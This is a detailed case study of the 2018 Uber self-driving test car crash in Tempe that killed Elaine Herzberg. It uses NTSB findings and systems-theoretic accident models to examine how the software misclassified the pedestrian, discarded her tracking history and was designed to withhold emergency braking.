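# The 2018 Uber Automated-Vehicle Fatality in Tempe as a Systems-Theoretic Case

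## What happened in Tempe, and what does a systems-theoretic reading look for?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency, but did not intervene in time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its report twenty months later. That report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), remains the main source for the facts. Safety researchers have since analysed the crash with systems-theoretic methods, which are used to examine how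 people, organisations and machines keep a dangerous process under control, and where that control fails.

### The crash

The collision happened at 9:58 p.m. on the northbound side of North Mill Avenue, where the speed limit is 45 mph (72 km/h) and the road widens to 51 feet for left-turn lanes. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg set out from the median, a landscaped strip about 71 feet wide at that point, and walked east with the bicycle at her left side. Brick paving in the shape of an X made the median look like a footpath, although it had four signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

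The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle. Uber, a ride-hailing company, had set up its Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) in 2015 to develop automated vehicles. Uber ATG added a lidar unit (which measures distance with laser light), eight radars, eleven cameras and the computers to process their data. This equipment and its software made up the automated driving system (ADS). On routes that Uber ATG had mapped, the ADS did all the driving, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights. Uber ATG kept 40 such cars in Tempe, with 254 operators and 16 supervisors, to test the ADS and gather data for improving it.

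Volvo had built the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without driver input to prevent or soften a collision. Neither was active that night. Uber ATG had designed the test car to switch both off whenever the ADS was driving, and Volvo had made this possible.

The operator, aged 44, was alone in the car; until the autumn of 2017, Uber ATG had put two people in each vehicle. She had been told to watch the road and the ADS, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene if there was a risk of collision. She had been on public roads for 39 minutes and was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. The ADS had been driving continuously for the last 19 minutes.

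Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The ADS tracked her until the collision, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and never correctly predicted her path. It did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber ATG had designed it to withhold emergency braking in that situation and to rely on the operator.

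The operator had looked down about 6 seconds before impact, towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up with about a second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the front of the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene, and the operator was unhurt. The car had slowed on the approach for a planned right turn at the next intersection, not for Herzberg.

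Most of this sequence rests on data that Uber ATG supplied. NTSB investigators compared the speed and motion data with data from Volvo's separate built-in recorders, and the two matched. Volvo's recorders did not capture how the ADS had classified Herzberg, so that part of the sequence depends on Uber ATG's own log.

Arizona had little involvement in Uber ATG's testing. A governor's order of August 2015 allowed companies to test automated vehicles with or without a person inside, provided that someone could direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. A second order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, required a written statement of compliance only for vehicles with nobody inside. Uber ATG's cars always carried an operator, so the company never filed a statement or an application with the state. Eight days after the crash, the governor told the Arizona Department of Transportation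 to suspend the company's testing.

### What the NTSB concluded

Congress has charged the NTSB with determining the probable causes of transport accidents and issuing safety recommendations to prevent future ones. The agency does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A statement of probable cause is therefore not a finding that the person it names was at fault, though readers may easily take it for one.

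In the Tempe case the NTSB gave as the probable cause "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the ADS, "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". Five contributing factors follow, in this order:

1. Uber ATG's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk
2. Uber ATG's ineffective oversight of its vehicle operators
3. Uber ATG's lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with automation complacency, the poor monitoring that sets in when a person supervises a system that rarely fails
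4. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
5. The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The NTSB attributed the first three to Uber ATG's "inadequate safety culture". Safety culture means the shared values, habits and competences that shape how an organisation manages safety. The NTSB listed the last two separately as "further factors". Short accounts of the crash often lose this distinction, either by mentioning only the distracted operator or by listing the operator, the company, the pedestrian and the state as if the NTSB had given them equal weight.

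The statement does not mention a software defect. The NTSB addresses the ADS in its separate list of findings, where it faulted Uber ATG for not adequately managing the foreseeable risk that the system would misclassify a person crossing midblock and mispredict her path. On this view, perception errors are normal in a system still under development, and the developer has a duty to provide other protections against them.

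The NTSB's six recommendations support the same reading, since all of them went to organisations: two to the federal regulator of vehicle safety, two to Arizona, one to the national association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber ATG. Whether the operator should come first among the causes is debatable, but the NTSB plainly expected these organisations to provide the remedies.

### Broken parts and inadequate control

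An accident can happen because a part breaks, or because nothing keeps the parts, taken together, within safe limits, even though each one works as its designers intended. A home heating system shows the difference.

Suppose an elderly man sleeps in a back bedroom that has to stay above 18 °C. The heating engineer mounted the thermostat's sensor in the hall, directly above a radiator. On a cold night the radiator warms the sensor to 21 °C, the thermostat switches the boiler off, and the bedroom sinks to 12 °C. A technician who tests the equipment the next morning will find that the sensor is accurate, the thermostat switches at the right reading, and the boiler responds to every command. Replacing any of the three with a more reliable model would leave the bedroom just as cold.

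*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, describes an industrial accident with the same form. At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were. When a signal indicated that a gearbox was low on oil, the software sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

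Every component, including the software, met its specification, so in that sense nothing had failed. A rule about how two components had to work together was missing: the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Leveson uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "system accident" for losses of this kind and contrasts them with component failure accidents. The distinction also separates safety from reliability. An engineer can determine a valve's reliability by testing it alone, but its safety depends on the plant around it.

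Leveson developed STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, from such cases. Its basic unit is a constraint, whereas older models start from an event. An accident happens when a system violates a safety constraint, and the investigator has to find out why the controls that should have enforced it did not. The table sets out the vocabulary, with the cold bedroom and the Tempe crash as examples.

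| Term | Meaning | The cold bedroom | Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety constraint | A condition the system must keep to if a loss is to be avoided | The bedroom stays above 18 °C | The car does not hit a person in the road |
| Control action | A command by which a controller changes the process | The thermostat switches the boiler on or off | The ADS or the operator brakes or steers |
| Feedback | Information about the state of the process that returns to the controller | The temperature reading from the hall | Sensor data for the ADS; the view of the road for the operator |
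| Process model | The controller's picture of what it controls, on which it bases its actions | A single value, 21 °C | The label and predicted path the ADS holds for each object; the operator's idea of how well the ADS is driving |
| Control structure | The hierarchy of people, organisations and machines that constrain the process, with the commands and feedback between them | Thermostat, occupant, landlord, building inspectors | ADS, operator, Uber ATG's management, state and federal government |

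In the bedroom case, the fault lies in the feedback. The misplaced sensor gives the thermostat a false process model, and the thermostat then takes an action that would be correct if the model were true. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, stress that a process model always reflects reality imperfectly and may be wrong. People have process models too. Leveson points out that someone who supervises an automated controller needs one model of the process and another of how the automation behaves. The Tempe operator needed both models because the operator had to watch both the road and the driving system.

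Besides problems with feedback, a systems-theoretic analyst looks for wrong commands, correct commands that were badly carried out, and necessary constraints that nobody set. Leveson applies the same checklist at every level of the hierarchy. A company that does not know what its test drivers are doing, for example, has a feedback problem.

This idea of stacked controllers owes much to Jens Rasmussen, who worked for decades on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he treated safety as a control problem that runs from legislators through regulators, company managers and staff down to the hazardous process. Researchers usually study each level within its own discipline, from political science to mechanical engineering, and so miss what passes between levels. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its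 measuring channel," so information has to travel up as reliably as instructions travel down.

Rasmussen also explained why looking for the person who made a mistake helps so little. Workers constantly adapt written rules to the job, so after an accident an investigator can nearly always find somebody who broke one. Pressure to cut costs and save effort moves the organisation towards the edge of safe operation through small, locally sensible steps. Once it is there, some ordinary variation in behaviour will set off an accident, and if that variation had not, another would have.

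Leveson kept Rasmussen's hierarchy in her model, STAMP, and extended it in two ways. Rasmussen described the organisational levels in terms of control but still charted what happened within and between them as chains of events. STAMP extends the control account down to the machinery and its software. It also adds a second hierarchy for developing a system, alongside the one for operating it, since a manufacturer often designs what somebody else will run. In Tempe, Uber ATG belonged to both hierarchies because it wrote the software, hired the operators and sent the cars onto public roads.

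Leveson objects to event chains because the analyst's choices decide what counts as the cause. Her example is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. A pilot who meant to steer for a radio beacon called Rozo typed only the letter R into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them, including pilot error, poor training, the design of the flight computer and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each is plausible and sufficient on its own, so which one an investigator picks depends on the investigator. More than twenty years after the 2004 paper, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) still argues that standard tools such as fault trees rest on assumptions about the causes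 of accidents that are no longer complete.

STAMP's own weakness is its breadth. Leveson's definition also covers component failures, since a well-designed system should cope with a broken part. Every accident therefore counts as inadequate control, so applying that label to a particular accident doesn't explain it. An explanation has to identify which constraint the system violated, who or what was supposed to enforce it, and what they knew at the time. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), the procedure for investigating past accidents with STAMP, is used to collect those details.

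Tempe is a hard test of the distinction between broken parts and inadequate control, because investigators found so little that was broken. NTSB staff examined the car's brakes, lights, suspension, electrical system, wheels and tyres and found no defect that could have affected its performance. Uber ATG had recalibrated the ADS sensors five days before the crash. The reactor software in England did exactly what its specification required, but it is much less clear that the same holds for software that tracked a woman for more than five seconds without once classifying her as a pedestrian. Even if that counts as a component failure, the ADS reported no sensor or system failure at any point in the trip, including the last 5.6 seconds. Self-checks can catch a dead sensor or a lost data stream, but they have no obvious way to catch good data under the wrong label.

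## Why did the software not predict that the pedestrian would cross?

The ADS predicted an object's path partly from its classification of the object. A vehicle in a traffic lane will probably continue along it, while a pedestrian may walk across it, so a wrong classification could lead to a wrong prediction even if every distance measurement was right. The ADS kept reclassifying Herzberg as she crossed, and each time it stopped using the movement it had already recorded for her.

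### From sensors to a predicted path

In *Inside a Self-Driving Uber* (2018), a conference talk given twelve days before the crash, Uber ATG engineer Matt Ranney described the order in which the company's software worked. Perception software finds the objects around the car and labels them. Prediction software estimates where each one will be over the next several seconds. Planning software chooses a course that avoids them, and the controls turn that course into steering, acceleration and braking. Planning therefore depends on the labels and predicted paths from the earlier stages.

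The test car used three main kinds of sensor. The lidar on the roof covered the full circle around the car, with a range of over 100 metres. The radars could reach 180 metres, but only in a 20-degree field of view. The forward cameras supplied images for detecting and classifying obstacles and for reading signs and traffic lights. The ADS combined the data from these sensors into one picture of the surroundings. Its priority scheme favoured tracking by some sensors over others and took account of how recent each observation was. The ADS classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other.

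The label helped determine the object's goal, the direction an object of that kind would normally head. The NTSB's example is a vehicle in a travel lane, whose goal would generally be to continue along the lane with the traffic. The ADS used this goal and the object's tracking history to generate several possible paths, which it updated with each new position. If a predicted path crossed the car's path, the ADS changed its plan.

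A similar lane rule appears in *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving* (2018), which Uber ATG researchers published five months after the crash. One of several simpler methods they compared with their own assigned each vehicle to the lanes within 5 metres and assumed that it would follow one of them. This rule suits ordinary traffic but will fail for anything that crosses a lane at a right angle.

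The ADS assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It treated the object as stationary and disregarded it unless it was already directly in the car's path. The ADS also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Whenever the ADS changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions and restarted its prediction without them.

### The log

The table summarizes the NTSB's version of the software log up to when the ADS registered an emergency. Between entries, the ADS kept the last label and predicted path.

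| Seconds before impact | Label and sensor | Predicted path | Response to the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the car's lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between static and along the left through lane | None |
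| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object, to its right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane | Registers an emergency; withholds braking |

Radar detected Herzberg first, which fits its longer range, and estimated her speed. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the ADS did not carry over that estimate. It treated her as a new object with no history and could not determine her velocity. All the later labels in the log came from lidar and none from the cameras. The cameras may have provided little useful data until about 2 seconds before impact, when Herzberg became visible in the forward camera's recording.

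The pedestrian was walking east across the lanes the whole time, but the ADS alternated between predicting that she would stay where she was and predicting that she would travel north with the traffic. Neither prediction had her entering the car's lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the static forecast also led the ADS to plan to pass the object on the right, the side Herzberg was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds that manoeuvre was no longer possible. The forecast at 1.2 seconds was the first to put her fully in the car's path, but it treated her as a bicycle travelling along the lane ahead of the car. The ADS never predicted that she would walk into the lane, and detected the danger only once she had reached it.

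### Label, history and goal

The NTSB gives three reasons why the automated driving system could not predict the pedestrian's path: it never labelled her a pedestrian, it discarded an object's history whenever the label changed, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. Fixing one of these limitations would not have fixed the others.

The missing label was a recognition problem, which the NTSB explains only by remarking that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. Herzberg's bicycle may have contributed, since a person wheeling one has a different shape from a person walking alone. Shape does affect some lidar classifiers. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that labelled 47 of 48 road users correctly, judged by the label each one carried for most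 of its track. The exception was a cyclist who rode straight towards the sensor, so that the narrow front view resembled a pedestrian. Like Uber ATG's software, the system could also switch an object from class to class, in its case while its estimate of the object's size was still growing.

The 2025 paper suggests giving the classifier a memory, so that it favors the most probable label over the whole track instead of a brief one. Under Uber ATG's rule, a brief change of label could instead make the software discard the object's earlier positions. The company may have had a sensible reason for this, since those positions may belong to the wrong object if the software has mixed up two, but the NTSB does not give the company's reasons. Still, Herzberg's earlier positions were measurements of where something had been, and changing its label did not make them wrong.

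Even keeping the history might not have been enough. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the ADS had about a second of movement history, during which Herzberg walked some 5 feet sideways. It still predicted travel along the left through lane. Apparently the goal it assigned to a bicycle outweighed the motion it had observed. This inference from the log suggests that the way the ADS combined history with goals was also at fault.

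The missing crossing goal would have applied only to people the ADS had already recognised as pedestrians. The ADS never recognised Herzberg as one, so the omission could not have affected her. If Uber ATG had added the goal and changed nothing else, the log would presumably have looked the same. The NTSB explains that, even without the goal, the ADS might still predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed velocity, but only if it continually detected and classified that person as a pedestrian. Herzberg's classification was not stable, so the ADS could not predict her crossing this way.

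One sentence in the NTSB report conflates the label with the goal. It attributes both the missing pedestrian label and the wrong predicted path to her crossing "at a location without a crosswalk" and to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical report from the same investigation, contains a similar sentence. Read literally, it means the software could label someone a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, read it this way and said that the model used closeness to a crosswalk as a feature for classifying pedestrians.

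The rest of the report, however, suggests that the software could label someone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The report's description of classification refers to the three sensor systems and does not mention crosswalks. Its analysis states that the ADS could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. The passage about observed velocities would be pointless if the software could label people as pedestrians only at crosswalks. The better reading is that the absence of a crosswalk affected the choice of goal, and that the failure to label Herzberg correctly had some other cause, which the NTSB did not identify.

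### What a simple forecast would have given

The NTSB's measurements allow a rough check on how much the tracking history was worth. The arithmetic here is the author's own.

The road was 51 feet wide, with two through lanes of 13.6 feet each and a bicycle lane of 4 feet. Measured from the median kerb, the left through lane therefore ran from 19.8 to 33.4 feet and the car's lane from 33.4 to 47 feet.

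Herzberg was about 10 feet from the kerb at 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, so she was about 19.8 feet from the kerb. If the car struck her near the middle of its lane, at about 40 feet, she walked 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, an average of 5.4 feet per second. Her speed was 5.8 feet per second between the first two positions and 5.2 between the last two. Since the positions are approximate, her speed can be rounded to 5 feet per second (3.4 mph).

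The simplest way to use this speed is a constant-velocity forecast, which assumes that an object will keep its present speed and direction. Chou, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets*, a paper from Uber ATG, report that the tracking software in most autonomous systems used either this model or Brownian motion, which treats movement as random drift. At 3.9 seconds before impact, with her history kept, the constant-velocity forecast for her position when the car arrives is:

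19.8 ft + (5 ft/s × 3.9 s) = 39.3 ft

That is close to the middle of the car's lane. If the software wipes the history and treats her as static, her speed drops out:

19.8 ft + (0 ft/s × 3.9 s) = 19.8 ft

This leaves the pedestrian a full lane's width to the left of the car's lane, so there is no conflict to avoid. If the software instead assumes that her goal is to follow the lane, it still predicts no conflict, because an object travelling north in the left through lane never enters the lane beside it.

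Her exact speed hardly matters, because any speed between about 3.5 and 7 feet per second would have put her in the car's lane when the car arrived. The car was then still 243 feet from the point of impact, and immediate, steady braking at a little under 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity) would have stopped it within that distance.

The same calculation at 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label changed to "bicycle", puts Herzberg about 26 feet from the kerb. The constant-velocity forecast still places her 39 feet from the kerb at impact, while the static one leaves her 7 feet short of the car's lane. A static forecast improves only as the person nears the danger, so it gives almost no warning. At 5 feet per second, she would have reached the edge of the car's lane about 1.2 seconds before impact, which is when the ADS registered the emergency.

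The example makes the problem look easier than it was, because it assumes a clean estimate of her speed and that she would keep walking. Real measurements are noisy, and people stop at lane lines or turn back. Chou and colleagues point out that models of this kind fail over longer periods because they leave out the surroundings to which people respond. A car that relied entirely on such a forecast would sometimes brake for people who were about to stop. Still, the forecast would have given the ADS a reason to slow down early, which the static forecast did not.

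### The changes after the crash and Uber's simulation

After the crash, Uber ATG changed how the ADS predicted paths. The revised version used all of an object's previous locations, even when its label changed, and could assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing midblock.

NTSB investigators asked how the technical changes might have affected the crash, and Uber ATG ran a simulation with a version of the software from September 2018. According to the company, the new software correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path, began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and prevented the crash. At 4.5 seconds before the actual impact, according to the log, the software classified her as a stationary "other".

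According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the simulation used the sensor data from the crash itself. Its result therefore suggests that the car's sensors had gathered enough information for better software to recognise Herzberg in time, in the dark and with her bicycle beside her.

Uber ATG's test of the new software on the crash scenario is weak evidence that the software was safe in general. Uber ATG ran the test, and the NTSB reported what the company told it. The company also knew the scenario beforehand, including the pedestrian's positions, and had spent six months changing the software in response to the crash. Success in that one case doesn't show how often the new version would mislabel other people wheeling bicycles, or predict a crossing for someone who was merely standing at the kerb. Uber ATG reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms after it resumed road tests,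 but those tests ran at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

The simulation cannot show which change made the difference either. The September version contained other changes besides those the NTSB described. In *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*, Brad Templeton, who once advised Uber ATG, lists several improvements from the company's safety documents, including faster processing, better perception and better treatment of uncertainty in predicted paths. He also mentions improved velocity estimates and considers velocity estimation the key technical failure in the crash. That fits the log, in which the ADS repeatedly lost the history it could have used to compute a velocity. But in the simulation the new software also got the label right. With a steady pedestrian label, the old rule about discarding history might not have applied, so the result does not show whether keeping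 the history would have saved Herzberg if the labels had kept changing.

Replayed data have another limitation. In a recorded talk, also titled *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, Ranney explained that when Uber ATG ran logged sensor data back through its software, other road users could only repeat what they had done in the log. Ranney showed an example in which the simulated car stopped and the recorded traffic behind it drove straight through it. If Uber ATG used this method for the Tempe crash, the limitation does not affect the label or the first prediction, because both came before the simulated car began to brake. The evidence that the car would have missed her is less direct, because a real pedestrian might have reacted to a slowing car by stopping or hurrying.

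### Which parts were learned

The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms, as something the development of automated driving relies on. It does not state which parts of the crash car's software were trained on data and which were written by hand. Ryan et al. (2024) give a more definite account of the crash in *What's my role?*, in which machine-learning components detected and classified objects and also predicted their trajectories.

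In a talk on Uber ATG's software, Ranney described perception as "mostly learned models", trained on scenes in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Ranney said prediction combined hand-coded algorithms with learned models and was "not a pure machine learning solution by any means". A learned classifier therefore probably produced the changing labels the software gave Herzberg, but this is not established, because the talk covers the software in general and does not refer to the version in the crash car.

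The way the software treated those labels looks more like deliberate engineering. The NTSB attributes the loss of tracking history to the design of the ADS, and it says that, as a general rule, the system assigned no goals to "other" objects or to pedestrians away from crosswalks. Engineers could presumably have changed such rules without retraining the classifier on people with bicycles.

The NTSB's account does not establish whether the lane goals came from a rule written by a programmer or from a model that learned from recorded traffic that bicycles follow their lanes. It also does not explain why the ADS treated a newly labelled bicycle as static 2.6 seconds before impact but immediately gave one a goal at 1.2 seconds. The repair depends on whether the behavior was programmed or learned. Chou and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the movements of pedestrians and cyclists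 from an overhead image of the map and nearby traffic, and they later tested it on Uber ATG's vehicles. If such a network wrongly expects cyclists to keep to their lanes, engineers would have to change its training or add a check outside it, because there is no single line of code to delete.

The NTSB's table does not include any measure of the ADS's confidence in its labels, so it does not show how close the ADS came to choosing "pedestrian". The report also does not establish how often labels had changed like this before. Uber ATG's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians. Ranney said that the cars logged all their data and that staff searched the logs for interesting events. If the ADS had treated earlier jaywalkers in the same way, the evidence was probably in Uber ATG's logs.

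## Why did the car not brake before the impact?

Uber ATG had designed the car not to brake when the ADS registered an emergency. At that moment, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres (73 feet) from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. The repeated relabelling had used up most of the available time, but the brakes worked and the road was dry.

Accounts of the crash often use "disabled emergency braking" to describe three separate design decisions. Uber ATG switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving. It made the ADS wait one second before braking hard. It also did not let the ADS brake hard only to reduce the severity of a crash it could not avoid.

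### The three decisions

Volvo sold its collision warning and AEB under the name City Safety. The version in the test car could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals as well as vehicles. The NTSB reports that, according to Volvo and Uber, City Safety could not run alongside the ADS. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so they were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent braking commands. Switching off one controller removes the hazard of conflicting commands, but the other controller then has to perform the functions of both.

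Uber ATG had limited how sharply the ADS could brake. Its maximum deceleration was 7 m/s² (0.71 g), which takes nearly 16 mph off a car's speed every second. Uber ATG also limited the jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum. If preventing a collision required exceeding either limit, the ADS treated the situation as an emergency.

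When the ADS detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. This delay was called action suppression. The operator could take over during that second, but the ADS did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber ATG told the NTSB that it added the delay because it feared false alarms, in which the ADS would detect a hazard that did not exist and make an extreme manoeuvre.

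If the ADS could still prevent the collision within its limits after the second had passed, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The NTSB gives no separate reason for ruling out hard braking in that case, although the worry about false alarms presumably applied there too.

Together, these rules worked worst when the obstacle was real. An emergency was by definition a situation that the ADS could not resolve within its limits, and after another second without braking the car would be even closer to the obstacle. The ADS could therefore brake hard only if something had changed, such as the person moving on, or the ADS finding a way around or correcting a mistaken measurement. If a real obstacle stayed in the way, the car would only slow gradually.

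### The last 1.2 seconds

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS detected that it could no longer steer around Herzberg as planned, and action suppression began. The car's speed fell from 43.2 to 40.5 mph over the next second, but only because the ADS was already slowing for the planned right turn.

Action suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian. Preventing the collision still required harder braking than the ADS was designed to apply, so the ADS sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which disengaged the ADS.

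The NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown had started by then, because of a slight communication delay. The logged speeds are some evidence that it had, since the car lost 1.5 mph in 0.18 seconds, about three times as fast as it was slowing in the second before. Either way, the slowdown made almost no difference to the speed of impact.

The NTSB's May 2018 *Preliminary Report* described the braking differently. It placed the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and gave 6.5 m/s² as the threshold for emergency braking. It also repeated Uber's statement that the car did not make any emergency braking manoeuvres under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and said that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report instead described the one-second delay and the conditional rule that applied after it, and recorded the late alert.

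Some well-known criticism of Uber relies on the earlier version. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers, quoted it in *Reality check* (2018), as did the news site Business Insider in a late-2018 investigation. Both said the car could not brake in an emergency. This oversimplifies the design, but it is close to what happened in Tempe, where the alert came too late for anyone to act on it.

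### What harder braking would have achieved

The log makes it possible to estimate how much each restriction mattered. The calculation is the author's own. The distance to the point of impact comes from averaging the logged speeds between entries:

- from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, 43.2 falling to 40.5 mph: 18.7 m
- from 0.2 to 0.02 seconds, 40.5 falling to 39.0 mph: 3.2 m
- the last 0.02 seconds, at 39.0 mph: 0.35 m

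The total is about 22.3 m, and the car covered more than four-fifths of it during action suppression. A car that starts at speed v₀ and brakes at a constant deceleration a over a distance d has a remaining speed v given by v² = v₀² − 2ad. With an initial speed of 19.31 metres per second (43.2 mph) and braking at 7 m/s²:

v² = 19.31² − (2 × 7 × 22.26) ≈ 61, so v ≈ 7.8 m/s, or 17.5 mph

The table compares this with other kinds of braking. Every case assumes the ADS decides instantly and the brakes have no build-up time of their own. Where a jerk limit applies, deceleration starts from zero.

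| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², with the 5 m/s³ jerk limit | 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| 7 m/s², after a delay of 0.3 seconds | 27 mph (43 km/h) |
| 7 m/s², at once | 17.5 mph (28 km/h) |
| 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²), at once | Stops about 1.6 m short |

The Tempe police measured the average deceleration that the car could achieve on that stretch of road as 0.92 g. At that rate, the car could in theory have stopped 1.6 metres short of Herzberg even at this late stage. But a car at 43 mph travels 1.6 metres in less than a tenth of a second, so any ordinary delay in the brakes would have used up that margin. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph.

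The NTSB sets an earlier deadline. It calculates that an attentive driver had to brake fully about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time, and it appears to have counted back the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes. This method is cautious because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point than one that keeps its speed.

Removing action suppression, which has attracted much of the criticism, would have helped little on its own. If the ADS had started braking at once and kept to its deceleration and jerk limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, or about 31 mph allowing for the slight deceleration already under way. Because of the jerk limit, the car would have reached her before its deceleration got to 7 m/s².

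Under both limits, stopping from 43 mph takes about 40 metres, a distance the car covers in roughly 2 seconds at that speed. The ADS therefore had to recognise a stationary obstacle about 2 seconds before reaching it, or leave the response to the operator. It first placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, too late to stop within the limits.

An alert at the start of action suppression would also have come too late to save Herzberg. IIHS puts a driver's best-case reaction time at about one second. An operator who reacted that fast would have started braking 0.2 seconds before impact, and even with braking at 0.92 g, the car would have hit her at about 36 mph.

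### Would Volvo's system have prevented the crash?

Volvo's collision warning would have come earlier, according to a simulation the company ran for the investigation. Volvo used the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In each variation she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, but her speed and crossing angle differed between variations. The simulated system recognised her as being on a collision course at 50 metres, where she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's view. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact.

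Volvo assumed that the driver did nothing. The car still avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo's warning might have prevented the collision even without the automatic braking. By the calculation above, a driver who braked fully 1.2 seconds before impact could have stopped just in time, which leaves 1.3 seconds to react to the warning. An alert driver might have reacted that quickly, but one looking down at a phone might well have needed longer.

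The simulation's result is open to doubt. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. It also modeled a standard Volvo, whereas the test car carried eight extra radars on the same frequencies as Volvo's own. If Uber ATG had simply left City Safety on, interference from those radars might have made it perform worse than in the simulation.

The predicted speeds are also hard to reconcile with other figures in the same NTSB report. City Safety's pedestrian and cyclist function worked at up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. The system could slow the car by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. To hit someone at less than 10 mph, it would have had to slow the car by more than 33 mph. Volvo's stated limits may have been conservative, but the NTSB does not explain the discrepancy.

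Track tests provide some independent support. Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom recreated the crash at the same speed and, according to IIHS, in the dark. It used a standard 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy that pushed a bicycle across the road. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. IIHS had also tested an XC90 at 35 mph and found it extremely capable of avoiding a pedestrian. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. Only Thatcham's test matched the speed in Tempe, and its reported outcome ranges from a miss to a slower collision.

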